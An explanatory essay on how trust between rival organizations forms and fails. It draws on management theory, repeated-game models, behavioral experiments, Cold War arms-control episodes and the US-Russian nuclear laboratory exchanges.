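# How trust between rival research organizations is built and lost

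## What does it mean for rivals to trust each other?

Rival organizations sometimes depend on each other when a betrayal would hurt them badly. American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories began working together in 1992, shortly after the Soviet Union broke up. Competing chip manufacturers have pooled research, airlines share reports of near-accidents, and the companies developing the most capable AI models now face similar choices. Rivals trust each other when each is willing to leave itself open to harm by the other because it expects the other not to take advantage. Researchers in management, economics, sociology and game theory have studied how this willingness arises and ends, but they disagree about some basics, including whether an organization is capable of trust.

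### Trust, verification, reliance and liking

The definition is slightly shortened from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, the starting point for most later work on trust in management. They add that the willingness must hold whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control the other. Trust requires something to lose and another party who chooses what to do. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but this is not trust because the weather does not make choices.

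Reliance is broader than trust. An employee whose boss always punishes people who bring bad news can rely on the boss to do it again, so she keeps quiet. She may also work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts, because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. She is then relying on the manager, and she runs little risk from the colleague. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people can cooperate without trust when outside controls, low stakes or clearly matching motives remove the risk.

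Verification means checking by inspection, measurement or records that a promise is being kept, which reduces the risk that trust has to cover. A laboratory that has counted its rival's declared warheads no longer has to trust the declared number, but it still has to trust that there are no undeclared warheads. Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as a sign that a party is declining to take a risk, and they warn that strict controls can keep trust from forming because good behavior then looks like obedience. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Interorganizational Trust*, a review of the empirical work, Zaheer and Harris (2006) list a 1984 study by Van de Ven and Walker that found no support for the claim that monitoring and formal rules destroy trust. They also cite work by Poppo and Zenger (2002) linking more complex contracts with more trust.

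Trust is also different from liking. Negotiators can enjoy each other's company and still keep documents from each other. The same review includes a 1993 study by Moorman, Deshpande and Zaltman in which sincerity, tact and respect for confidences were associated with higher trust, while perceived congeniality was associated with lower trust.

Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of candidates to three qualities that a party looks for in another before it takes the risk of trusting it: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in the matter at hand. Benevolence is the wish to do the trusting party good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable, judged by past consistency, reports from third parties and whether deeds match words.

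Mayer and colleagues use mentors, managers and employees as their examples, and they caution that their model may not apply in other settings. Between rivals, the relative importance of its three factors, ability, benevolence and integrity, does change. Benevolence is scarce because each side gains when the other falls behind, so trust has to depend more on integrity. A rival needs ability to keep its promises, such as guarding a shared secret or controlling its own staff, but the same ability makes it more dangerous if it cheats. Mayer and colleagues also insist that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" Competitors can therefore trust each other over one hazard while competing without restraint on everything else.

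### Is it only calculated risk?

The economist Oliver Williamson thought that most talk of trust in business was a mistake. In *Opportunism and its Critics*, Williamson (1993) describes any exchange by its price, its hazard and its safeguards. A supplier that must make an investment a dishonest buyer could exploit will charge more without a safeguard than with one. Once farsighted parties have accounted for the hazard in their terms, Williamson thinks the word "trust" adds nothing, and he prefers "credible commitment". He adds that a good commercial contract may allow for breach when performance would be wasteful, whereas it makes little sense to speak of efficiently breaching someone's trust.

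Williamson's best-known example appears in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993). A Norwegian shipowner needed money to pay an Amsterdam shipyard for repairs. He telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros, and a manager there lent him £200,000 without a contract or any other paperwork. The sociologist James Coleman had offered this as a clear case of trust. Williamson replied that the bank knew the shipowner better than other lenders did and had the best prospect of future business from him. He concluded that the loan was a good bet and that calling it trust added nothing to the explanation.

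Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, accepts much of this and thinks it also undermines the definition of Mayer and colleagues, which rests on expectations about what the other party will do. He instead defines trust as reliance on the other party's commitment. A firm that has practical reasons for relying on a commitment is still trusting. But if it goes ahead only because the other side stands to profit from behaving well, it is betting rather than trusting. Cohen concedes that in both cases an onlooker would see two firms doing business without a contract.

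Other critics question how much the parties can calculate. James (2014), in *You can have your trust and calculativeness, too*, argues that under uncertainty nobody can devise safeguards that cover everything, so a party must also rely on the other's moral disposition and can be truly betrayed. The sociologist Lucien Karpik objects that Williamson assumes two parties who observe the same world and can calculate in common terms. This objection is strongest where secrecy is the rule. Unlike the Hambros manager, who knew the shipping trade, a weapons laboratory does not know what its counterpart is hiding and so cannot calculate the risk.

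In *Does Trust Matter?*, Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone (1998) surveyed 107 pairs of buyers and suppliers in electrical equipment manufacturing and measured trust between individuals separately from trust between the firms. The two were related but distinct, and they played different roles in negotiation and performance. This counts against treating trust as an empty label, because if it were one, the two kinds should not play different roles. It does not refute Williamson, because respondents who rated a partner as fair may have been shrewdly estimating the partner's incentives. The findings also may not apply to rivals, since the survey covered buyers and suppliers.

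Calculative trust is reliance based on the other side's incentives to keep its word, while relational trust is based on experience of its character and goodwill. Williamson would drop the first term, but it is worth keeping because the two kinds of trust should fail in different circumstances. If cheating becomes more advantageous, calculative trust should end at once, even if nobody has misbehaved. Relational trust can survive such a change, but a single discovered lie may end it.

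### Two games

Whether trust can produce cooperation depends on what each side gains by cheating. Game theorists use two simple models to distinguish the cases. In both, two parties choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect (cheat). Let R be each party's payoff when both cooperate, and P each party's payoff when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S.

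Two laboratories, A and B, might each promise not to pursue a dangerous weapon in secret. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by running a secret program, whatever the other does. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. A does better by defecting in either case, and so does B, so both defect and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

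The stag hunt is named after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a stag together, but any one of them can leave his post to catch a hare. In a stag hunt between two laboratories, each likes mutual restraint best and would start a secret program only out of fear that the other had one.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

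Now A's best choice depends on what it expects of B. Let p be the probability, in A's judgment, that B will cooperate. Cooperating gives A an expected payoff of pR + (1−p)S, and defecting gives pT + (1−p)P. Cooperation pays when

pR + (1−p)S > pT + (1−p)P,

which rearranges to p(R−T) > (1−p)(P−S). Solving for p gives the threshold

p* = (P−S) / (R−T+P−S).

With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/(1+2), or 2/3, so A must think B is at least twice as likely to keep faith as to break it. Mayer and colleagues similarly propose that a party takes the risk when its trust exceeds the risk it perceives in the situation.

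The threshold can prevent two parties from cooperating even when both want to. Suppose each laboratory puts the chance of the other's restraint at 60 percent. Cooperating is then worth 2.4 and defecting 2.6, so both defect, and each takes the other's program as proof that it was right to worry. Better information about each other's intentions would be enough to make cooperation possible, as would a smaller loss for a laboratory that cooperates while the other defects. If S rises from 0 to 1, for example, the threshold drops to one half.

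In the prisoner's dilemma, even a party certain that the other will cooperate does better by cheating, and the more the other trusts it, the easier cheating becomes. Trust alone can therefore solve the stag hunt, but solving the prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for cheating a cooperating partner would cut T from 4 to 2. The formula would then give a threshold of 2/3 again, and the game would become a stag hunt. The prospect of repeated play can have a similar effect.

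Real rivals seldom know which game they are in. A laboratory that discovers a rival's secret program cannot easily tell whether greed or fear motivated it, and the two call for opposite responses. Reassurance may end a program that began in fear, but it invites more cheating from a rival that simply profits from it.

### Who does the trusting?

Each player in these tables has one mind, but an organization contains factions that can disagree about whether the other side is honest. Staff also leave and directors retire, which raises the question of whether trust remains once everyone who made an agreement has gone. Schilke and Lumineau (2023), in *How Organizational Is Interorganizational Trust?*, compare this puzzle to the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one.

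Some scholars hold that only people trust, and that an organization is the setting in which they do it. Others hold that organizations have purposes and habits of their own, which newcomers absorb. Schilke and Lumineau propose that an organization trusts as a unit to the extent that its members share a strong sense of what it is, follow formal rules and have dense ties with one another. The rules matter a great deal because they determine which evidence about a partner counts and how much is enough, whoever holds the post. Outsiders, in turn, treat an organization as a single thing to be trusted when its members resemble one another, answer jointly for what it does, and keep it stable over time. These propositions come from theory and still need testing, but they fit the view in Zaheer and Harris that trust between organizations is an orientation its members share to a greater or lesser extent.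 Such an orientation does not require unanimity, since an organization can accept a risk through its ordinary procedures while some of its leaders object.

Individuals still matter, especially at the start. Schilke and Lumineau describe an earlier model in which trust begins with the few people who deal directly with the partner and becomes routine as more colleagues take part. Zaheer and Harris report that trust among executives matters most for forming alliances and settling disputes, while trust among middle managers matters most for running the work day to day.

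When a laboratory's leadership is divided, its partner also has to estimate who will stay in charge. Suppose the present directors would keep an agreement with probability 0.9 and their internal opponents with probability 0.2. If the directors have a 70 percent chance of staying in charge, the overall probability that the laboratory keeps its word is 0.69, just above the threshold of 2/3 in the stag hunt. If their chance falls to 60 percent, the overall probability falls to 0.62, and cooperating is no longer the partner's better choice, even though neither group has become less likely to keep the agreement. A standing agreement that also binds the opponents, and so raises the 0.2, may help the partner more than another friendly meeting with the directors.

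### Judging the historical cases

Many rivals have come to cooperate, but the cause may have been improved political relations rather than whatever the rivals did just beforehand. The American and Russian laboratories started their joint work after the Cold War had ended, when both governments had new reasons to permit it, so their visits and joint experiments could not have caused the improvement in relations that made them possible. Research on companies also has difficulty separating cause from effect. In one 1990 study, cooperation built trust, and trust led to satisfaction with the relationship. Zaheer and Harris remark that satisfaction would presumably lead to more cooperation, which makes the chain of causes circular. Some researchers have used repeated alliances as a proxy for trust, while others found that neither prior relations nor the length of a partnership was connected with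 trust.

Timing helps a little in judging whether cooperation depended on politics. If it continued after relations between the governments soured, good relations cannot fully explain it. Comparing the same two rivals in different fields over the same years also helps, since the political climate was the same for both fields.

Selection bias is harder to correct. A successful program leaves agreements, budgets and memoirs, while an overture that the other side ignored may leave one letter in a closed archive. Anyone who collects famous cases of cooperation will therefore find that exchanges, hotlines and joint projects nearly always "worked", without seeing how often rivals tried the same things and got nowhere. Spectacular betrayals are also well recorded, which biases the record in the opposite direction, but the quiet failures are still missing.

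Statements of confidence are poor evidence too, because they are easy to make and negotiators have reasons to make them. Mayer and colleagues advise researchers to measure risk-taking by what parties actually do. For the historical cases, that suggests asking whether the parties accepted a risk they had refused before. A laboratory meets this test if it admits foreign scientists to a site it had always closed to them, but not if it signs a declaration of friendship and keeps the site closed. The risk must be unchanged, however. If the site's secrets are out of date, or a new safeguard now protects them, opening it shows only that the laboratory has less to lose.

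## When does repeated dealing keep rivals honest?

A laboratory that cheats a rival today may need that rival's cooperation next year. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a party always does better by cheating, but the prospect of later rounds can make cheating a bad choice even for a purely selfish party. Game theorists call the weight of these later dealings in a present decision the shadow of the future. It can support calculative trust between complete cynics, provided that cheating is discovered soon enough and the contest is unlikely to end first.

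### The condition for cooperation

Suppose two laboratories play the prisoner's dilemma once every period, such as a month or a year. Each values a payoff next period at δ (delta) times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 counts as 9 when it is one period away and 8.1 when it is two periods away. Each laboratory cooperates until it learns that the other has defected, then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger.

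A laboratory that keeps its word receives R in every period, so its total is R + δR + δ²R + ..., or R/(1−δ). A cheat receives T for k periods, where k is the detection lag, the time between the start of cheating and the other side's response. After that it receives P forever. Its total is

T(1−δ^k)/(1−δ) + δ^k P/(1−δ).

Honesty pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1−δ) gives R ≥ T − δ^k(T−P), which rearranges to

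δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

T−R is the extra a cheat earns in each period before the other side responds, and T−P is the drop in its income afterwards. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is one half. If the other side responds after one period, δ has to be at least 0.5, which even a fairly impatient laboratory would satisfy. That minimum rises to 0.84 if the response takes four periods.

The contest may also end for good, for instance because one side reaches a goal that makes further rivalry pointless. If the probability of this is h in each period, the next period's payoff arrives with probability 1−h, so δ(1−h) replaces δ in the formula. With δ = 0.95 and a lag of four periods, cooperation fails once h exceeds about 11 percent, and this threshold is much lower for longer lags.

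| Periods before the response (k) | Lowest δ at which honesty pays, if h = 0 | Highest h at which honesty pays, if δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 11% |
| 8 | 0.92 | 3.5% |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.6% |

At the same δ, a lag of 14 periods makes cheating worthwhile even if the contest never ends. Inspection that shortens the lag can therefore make up for impatience or for a contest that is likely to end soon. The table assumes that cheating does not affect how the contest ends, as when a government abolishes both laboratories. In a race, cheating may decide who wins, and then the highest tolerable h is lower than the table shows.

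The same calculation applies to firms that keep prices high by mutual understanding. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, written for the European Commission, show that two firms that compete only once every k periods can sustain a high price if δ^k is at least one half. A steadily shrinking market scales δ down just as h does. When firms compete every period, moving from two firms to three raises the minimum δ from one half to two thirds, because each firm has a smaller share to protect and more customers to win from rivals. The US government applied this reasoning against colluding vaccine makers. It bought in bulk, which made its auctions larger and less frequent, so a firm that undercut its rivals gained more and was punished later.

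Ivaldi and colleagues add that retaliation must be in the injured firm's own interest when the time comes. Grim trigger meets this requirement, since neither side gains by cooperating alone once it expects the other to defect. Rivals are less likely to believe a laboratory that threatens to walk out of a joint project it badly needs.

Rivals have less reason to stay honest when they know the date their dealings will end than when they don't. In the last period, neither side has any future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Both can foresee this, so they have nothing to protect in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. In theory, then, two perfectly rational parties with a fixed ten-year agreement would break it at once.

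### Axelrod's tournaments

Grim trigger is a harsh rule for real rivals because a single lapse ends cooperation for good. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for better rules by inviting game theorists to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, and 14 people entered. He used the payoffs above, with S = 0. Every program met every other for 200 rounds, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to make the scores more reliable, according to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

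Axelrod published the results and asked for new entries. He received 62, from game theorists and readers of magazines for small-computer users. This time, a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued. Tit-for-tat won again. It never scored more than its opponent in any game, because it defects only in reply to a defection. Its total was high because it established cooperation with many programs and quickly limited its losses against the rest.

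The tournaments strongly influenced later game theory, as *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) documents, but the result depended on which programs entered. Axelrod worked out that tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. Someone submitted it to the second, where it finished 24th because some of the new programs exploited its slowness to retaliate. Nobody can now fully replicate the original contests, according to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), although the Fortran code from the second one survives and still runs.

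### What people do

A tournament identifies strategies that score well against a particular set of opponents, but people may not use those strategies. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools raw data on how people play from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether a pair would continue, and the players knew the odds. In theory, a 90 percent chance of another round has the same effect as a δ of 0.9. When a game ended, the players started another with new partners.

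The survey tests the formula above with k = 1. By their seventh game, 49 percent of players cooperated in the first round where δ was high enough for mutual cooperation to be in their interest, compared with 14 percent where it was not. The 49 percent is an average across treatments that ranged from almost nobody cooperating to nearly nine in ten.

Much of this variation comes from S, the payoff for cooperating alone, which does not appear in the formula. Once δ passes the bound, the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, where S does matter. Suppose a player with Axelrod's payoffs thinks her partner either follows grim trigger or always defects. At a δ of 0.55, just above the bound of 0.5, she should cooperate only if she puts the chance of grim trigger at 69 percent or more. At a δ of 0.9, a chance of 6 percent is enough. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only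 where the required confidence was low. An agreement between two rivals that barely satisfies the condition will therefore probably fail.

Experience also made players more responsive to the chance of another round. In a 1978 study by Roth and Murnighan, each participant played one game per treatment against a programmed opponent. Raising the chance of another round from about 10 to about 90 percent increased first-round cooperation only from 19 to 36 percent. From newer data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that the same change would increase it from 20 to 81 percent among people playing their fifteenth game, but only from 49 to 62 percent among people playing their first. The first-game estimates may be the better comparison for states and large companies, which play a few very long games.

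Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed length and the same expected number of rounds. People cooperated more when they did not know which round would be the last. A later experiment on contributions to a shared fund found no such difference in the average contribution, though contributions fell more between the first and last rounds when the length was fixed.

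The most direct evidence on detection lag comes from *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012). Friedman and Oprea paired students anonymously for 60 seconds and varied only how often each player could see and answer the other's move. When players could switch moves at any moment, the median pair spent 89 percent of the time in mutual cooperation. That fell to 25 percent when the minute was divided into eight subperiods, and to zero when each player made a single choice. In later sessions, cooperation never became established with two or four subperiods, but with 60 it came close to the level reached when players could switch at any moment.

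These players knew exactly when the game would end, yet in the free-switching version most of them kept cooperating until the last few seconds. Friedman and Oprea attribute this to how quickly players could respond. A player who waits too long to defect loses only what the other can gain in the 0.6 seconds or so before she reacts, while a player who defects early may lose cooperation for the rest of the minute. However, the students saw every defection immediately on a screen, whereas a weapons laboratory first has to find out that its rival has cheated.

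### When moves go wrong

An organization may also see cheating where there was none, because a rival's subordinate ignored an order or an instrument gave a false reading. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied this problem with 384 participants in a repeated game. After each round, there was a 7/8 chance of another. In the main treatments, a computer reversed each player's choice to cooperate or defect with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but they could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

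In a repeated game run by Fudenberg and colleagues, cooperating cost a player some points and gave the partner more. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, defecting forever was the only strategy that two rational players could both settle on, and people cooperated in 32 percent of rounds. They cooperated in 49, 61 and 59 percent at ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4. At the highest ratio, a modest error rate did not visibly reduce cooperation, which was 78 percent without errors and 82 percent when one move in sixteen went wrong. It fell to 59 percent when one in eight did.

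Tit-for-tat handles errors badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round while the first, copying the other's earlier cooperation, cooperates. They then swap roles each round until another error interrupts the pattern. Over a long game, even a very small error rate leaves the pair spending equal time in each of the four possible outcomes. With Axelrod's payoffs, each player then averages (3+0+5+1)/4, or 2.25 per round, compared with 3 under unbroken cooperation. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two apparent defections in a row, so a single accident doesn't trigger retaliation.

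The participants seem to have understood this. They kept cooperating after a partner's first defection in 42 percent of cases when there were no errors, and in 77 percent when one move in sixteen was an error. With errors, they were also more willing to return to cooperation after punishing someone. Fudenberg and colleagues then simulated what each strategy would earn against the mix that people had played. At the highest ratio and error rate, the more patient tit-for-two-tats earned 29.7 points per game, only slightly more than tit-for-tat at 29.0. Grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, earned 24.0, and constant defection earned 21.0. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications.

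Forgiving strategies can do poorly. At the lowest ratio, constant defection earned the most, and tit-for-two-tats earned less than half as much. A rival that knows it is facing tit-for-two-tats can also cheat every other round without provoking a response, which earns it an average of 4 points per round with Axelrod's payoffs.

Ivaldi and colleagues describe a similar balance for colluding firms that see only their own sales and so can't tell a rival's secret discount from weak demand. They do best by answering every bad month with a price war just long enough to deter cheating. If demand collapses by chance more than half the time, no price war is long enough. The firms have to punish even when they suspect weak demand was the cause, because otherwise every firm that cheated would blame weak demand.

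### Starting from distrust

Tit-for-tat can preserve cooperation but cannot create it between enemies, because two players who begin by defecting will copy each other's defection forever. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a way out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One country announces a small concession in advance, explains that its purpose is to reduce tension, and invites the other to respond however it chooses. It then carries out the concession on schedule, whether or not the other country has promised anything, and follows it with several more. The concessions must be verifiable and too small to weaken the first country's ability to retaliate. If the other country responds, the first makes larger concessions. If the other country takes advantage, the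 first answers that particular move firmly and leaves the offer open.

Friedman and Oprea's experiment offers some support for small first steps. A computer chose each pair's opening moves at random, and 95 percent of the pairs that did not start in mutual cooperation eventually reached it, typically in under three seconds. One player switched to cooperation and the other followed. The first player risked little, because they could switch back at once if the other did not follow.

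Small concessions are also weak evidence of good intentions, because a rival that intends to cheat can make them too. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, analyzes costly signals, acts that show good intentions because a party with bad ones would lose too much by them. His central result is that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

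Suppose laboratory B thinks A is equally likely to be trustworthy, with the stag hunt payoffs of the previous section (R = 4, T = 3), or untrustworthy, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs (R = 3, T = 4). In both games P = 2 and S = 0. B itself has the stag hunt payoffs, so it defects unless it is at least two-thirds sure that A is trustworthy, and for now it isn't. If a concession persuaded B to cooperate, a trustworthy A would cooperate and get 4 instead of 2, and an untrustworthy A would cheat and also get 4 instead of 2. Both would gain the same amount, so B learns something about A only if making the concession lowers their payoffs by different amounts.

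Giving up forward bases might lower a trustworthy A's payoff by 1 and an untrustworthy A's by 3, because the untrustworthy A wanted them for an attack. A trustworthy A would give them up if it saw a better than even chance that B would respond, and an untrustworthy A never would. Both kinds would make a friendly speech that lowered their payoff by 0.1, and neither would make a concession that lowered even a trustworthy A's payoff by 2.5. The signal does not have to be perfect. If trustworthy laboratories make the concession nine times in ten and untrustworthy ones three times in ten, seeing it raises B's confidence in A from 50 to 75 percent, which is enough.

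Scholars of international relations disagree about how often a state can find a concession that gives up enough to be believed but is still safe to make. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about each other, so even two peaceful states end up in conflict. Their opponents reply that peaceful states should always be able to find such a concession.

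### Kennedy's moves of 1963

On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming Western broadcasts. On June 20 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". On August 5 they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and in October Kennedy approved sales of wheat to the Soviet Union. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that this sequence was a real-world trial of Osgood's approach and that it worked, with each side responding to the other's gestures.

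The sequence fits the plan, but the first step carried little risk. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November, so it gave up little by pausing. American instruments could have picked up fallout from a secret Soviet atmospheric test within days. In Kydd's terms, the pause was a weak signal, although it was a sensible opening move in a repeated game.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also pushed the two sides together by frightening both governments, and the Soviet Union's quarrel with China gave it a reason to want calm in the West. The governments had already arranged the Moscow test ban talks that Kennedy announced in his speech, so the treaty was not simply a reply to his gesture. The moves of 1963 may have helped leaders who already wanted an agreement to reach one quickly, but they are poor evidence that small concessions can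 change the mind of a rival who doesn't want one.

### Gorbachev's moves of 1985 to 1988

Mikhail Gorbachev's first large gesture failed. In August 1985, five months after he took power, the Soviet Union stopped all nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. American officials dismissed the offer as propaganda and kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987, after 18 months without reciprocation, which is longer than Osgood's plan would normally require.

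Later steps were harder to dismiss. In a December 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, and the Soviet Union admitted American inspectors to its bases. In 1988 Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan. That December, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A government planning to attack or intimidate Western Europe would have wanted to keep those divisions. Kydd, whose main case is this period, argues that American leaders came to trust Gorbachev because of military sacrifices such as the withdrawals. President Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, said in Moscow in May 1988 that he had been talking about another era. Not everyone in Washington was convinced,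 and the Bush administration spent its first months in 1989 reviewing policy before committing itself.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue instead in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that the Soviet Union retreated mainly because it could no longer afford the contest. Its economy was falling further behind, and by common estimates it spent 15 to 20 percent of output on its armed forces, compared with about 6 percent in the United States. If they are right, the concessions are much weaker evidence of Soviet intentions than Kydd believes, because an exhausted but hostile leadership might have made them too. In the example above, weakness could reduce an untrustworthy laboratory's loss from giving up the bases from 3 to 1.5. The laboratory would then make the concession whenever it saw more than a 75 percent chance of a response.

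Economic decline alone does not easily explain the timing of the Soviet retreat. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, yet Gorbachev's predecessors kept building missiles and sent the army into Afghanistan. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that the costs kept rising and that by the late 1980s even conservative officials could see no good alternative to retreat. Economic weakness probably explains why the Soviet Union needed some relief better than it explains why Gorbachev sought it through unequal missile cuts and inspections.

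Which of these readings the United States accepted affected how long its trust should last. Trust based on Soviet exhaustion was calculative and would have had to end if the Soviet economy recovered. Trust in Gorbachev's intentions could have outlasted a recovery, but perhaps not a change of leader. The troop withdrawals had a military benefit whatever his motives were, because tank divisions that had gone home could not launch a surprise attack from East Germany.

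## What did exchanges of scientists between nuclear weapons laboratories achieve?

While Gorbachev was making his concessions, Soviet and American bomb designers met at each other's test sites to settle an argument about the size of nuclear explosions. These contacts led to the lab-to-lab program, in which US and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories worked together. It began in 1992 and, after a long decline, almost entirely ended in 2014. The scientists published hundreds of papers together and improved the protection of Russian plutonium and highly enriched uranium in buildings that had been closed to foreigners. It is harder to say how much of this was due to trust, because Russia was short of money and the United States was paying.

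### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it for 16 years. Both governments said they were observing the limit, but each suspected the other of cheating. About 160 such allegations were on file in Geneva by the late 1980s, according to Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round-table discussion among American scientists who took part in the exchanges.

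Much of the American suspicion came from a problem in seismology. Analysts estimated the yield of a Soviet test from the seismic waves that reached distant stations, using the formula

m = A + B log₁₀ q + b.

Here m is the seismic magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, A and B are constants derived from past tests, mostly in Nevada, and b corrects for the rock under the test site. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits them well. An analyst who leaves out b therefore overestimates a Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(b/B). If b were 0.3 and B were 0.75, the analyst would put a legal 120-kiloton test at 300 kilotons.

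Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed this error for false claims of Soviet cheating. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, recount that the United States had encountered the same problem in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska. They add that a few Soviet tests still came out above 150 kilotons after the best available correction, but by no more than random error would produce in a series of legal tests. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued instead that the Soviet Union was probably cheating and that the Carter administration had adopted the correction in 1977 to avoid a confrontation. Exchanging yield data would have helped to settle the dispute, but the treaty provided for this only after ratification, which the dispute was delaying.

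The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yields of Soviet nuclear tests with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb and calculate the yield from how fast the shock wave travels along the cable. The method is accurate, but it requires foreigners at the test site. Soviet negotiators preferred seismic measurements, and the two delegations made no progress for a year and a half. In September 1987 the foreign ministers proposed negotiations on trying out the methods on real explosions, each measured by both sides.

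In January 1988 twenty Americans visited Semipalatinsk, and a Soviet group visited Nevada later that month. In the Joint Verification Experiment that followed, the United States exploded a device in Nevada on August 17 while Soviet scientists took their own measurements in a hole next to it. In September the Americans measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk the same way. To calculate yields from shock speeds, both sides also had to model how the local rock behaves under extreme pressure. John Shaner, a shock-wave physicist at Los Alamos, recalled some worry that their models would disagree, but the results agreed well at both sites. Negotiators then worked until 1990 on the remaining details, including equipment that kept the cables from picking up secret information about the bomb. The Senate approved the treaty on September 25, 1990.

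Van der Vink and Paine give the measurements little credit for this. They argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits on testing and used doubts about verification to delay them. If they are right, the experiment removed an objection to further limits but didn't change the policy of opposing them. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team and later became Russia's minister of atomic energy, thought the experiment's main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. He told an American colleague that he had once sat on a committee that chose US cities as targets, and that the job would be harder now that he could put faces to them.

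### From magnetic fields to plutonium

During the Nevada test, one of the Soviet designers suggested to Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, that the two sides do joint science experiments next. In June 1989 Alexander Pavlovskii proposed a joint program in a letter to Max Fowler of Los Alamos. Both men used explosives to create extremely strong magnetic fields, and they had followed each other's work for 17 years before they met in 1982. Pavlovskii worked at Arzamas-16, now called Sarov, the secret city where Soviet scientists had designed their first atomic bomb. Fowler took the letter home but had no way to answer it.

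In October 1990 Mikhailov brought an American delegation to Arzamas-16. He had needed two discussions with Gorbachev's deputy to arrange the visit, and he did not ask for a return visit. The Soviet side was thus the first to accept a risk it had previously refused. Hecker later said that the Americans had long suspected their counterparts of wanting only intelligence. That December Los Alamos sent Washington a plan for cooperation that began with an exchange of laboratory directors, but Washington did not respond for about nine months.

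After the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, Energy Secretary James Watkins feared that impoverished Russian weapons designers would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or Iraq. He asked his laboratory directors how to keep the designers in Russia, and Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, suggested asking the Russian directors. In February 1992 the heads of the two Russian design laboratories visited Los Alamos and its American rival Livermore, and Hecker and Livermore's director went to Russia. The two Americans returned with a list of joint projects that ranged from basic physics to weapons safety and the control of nuclear materials. Watkins approved the physics projects almost at once but sent the rest through the ordinary government process.

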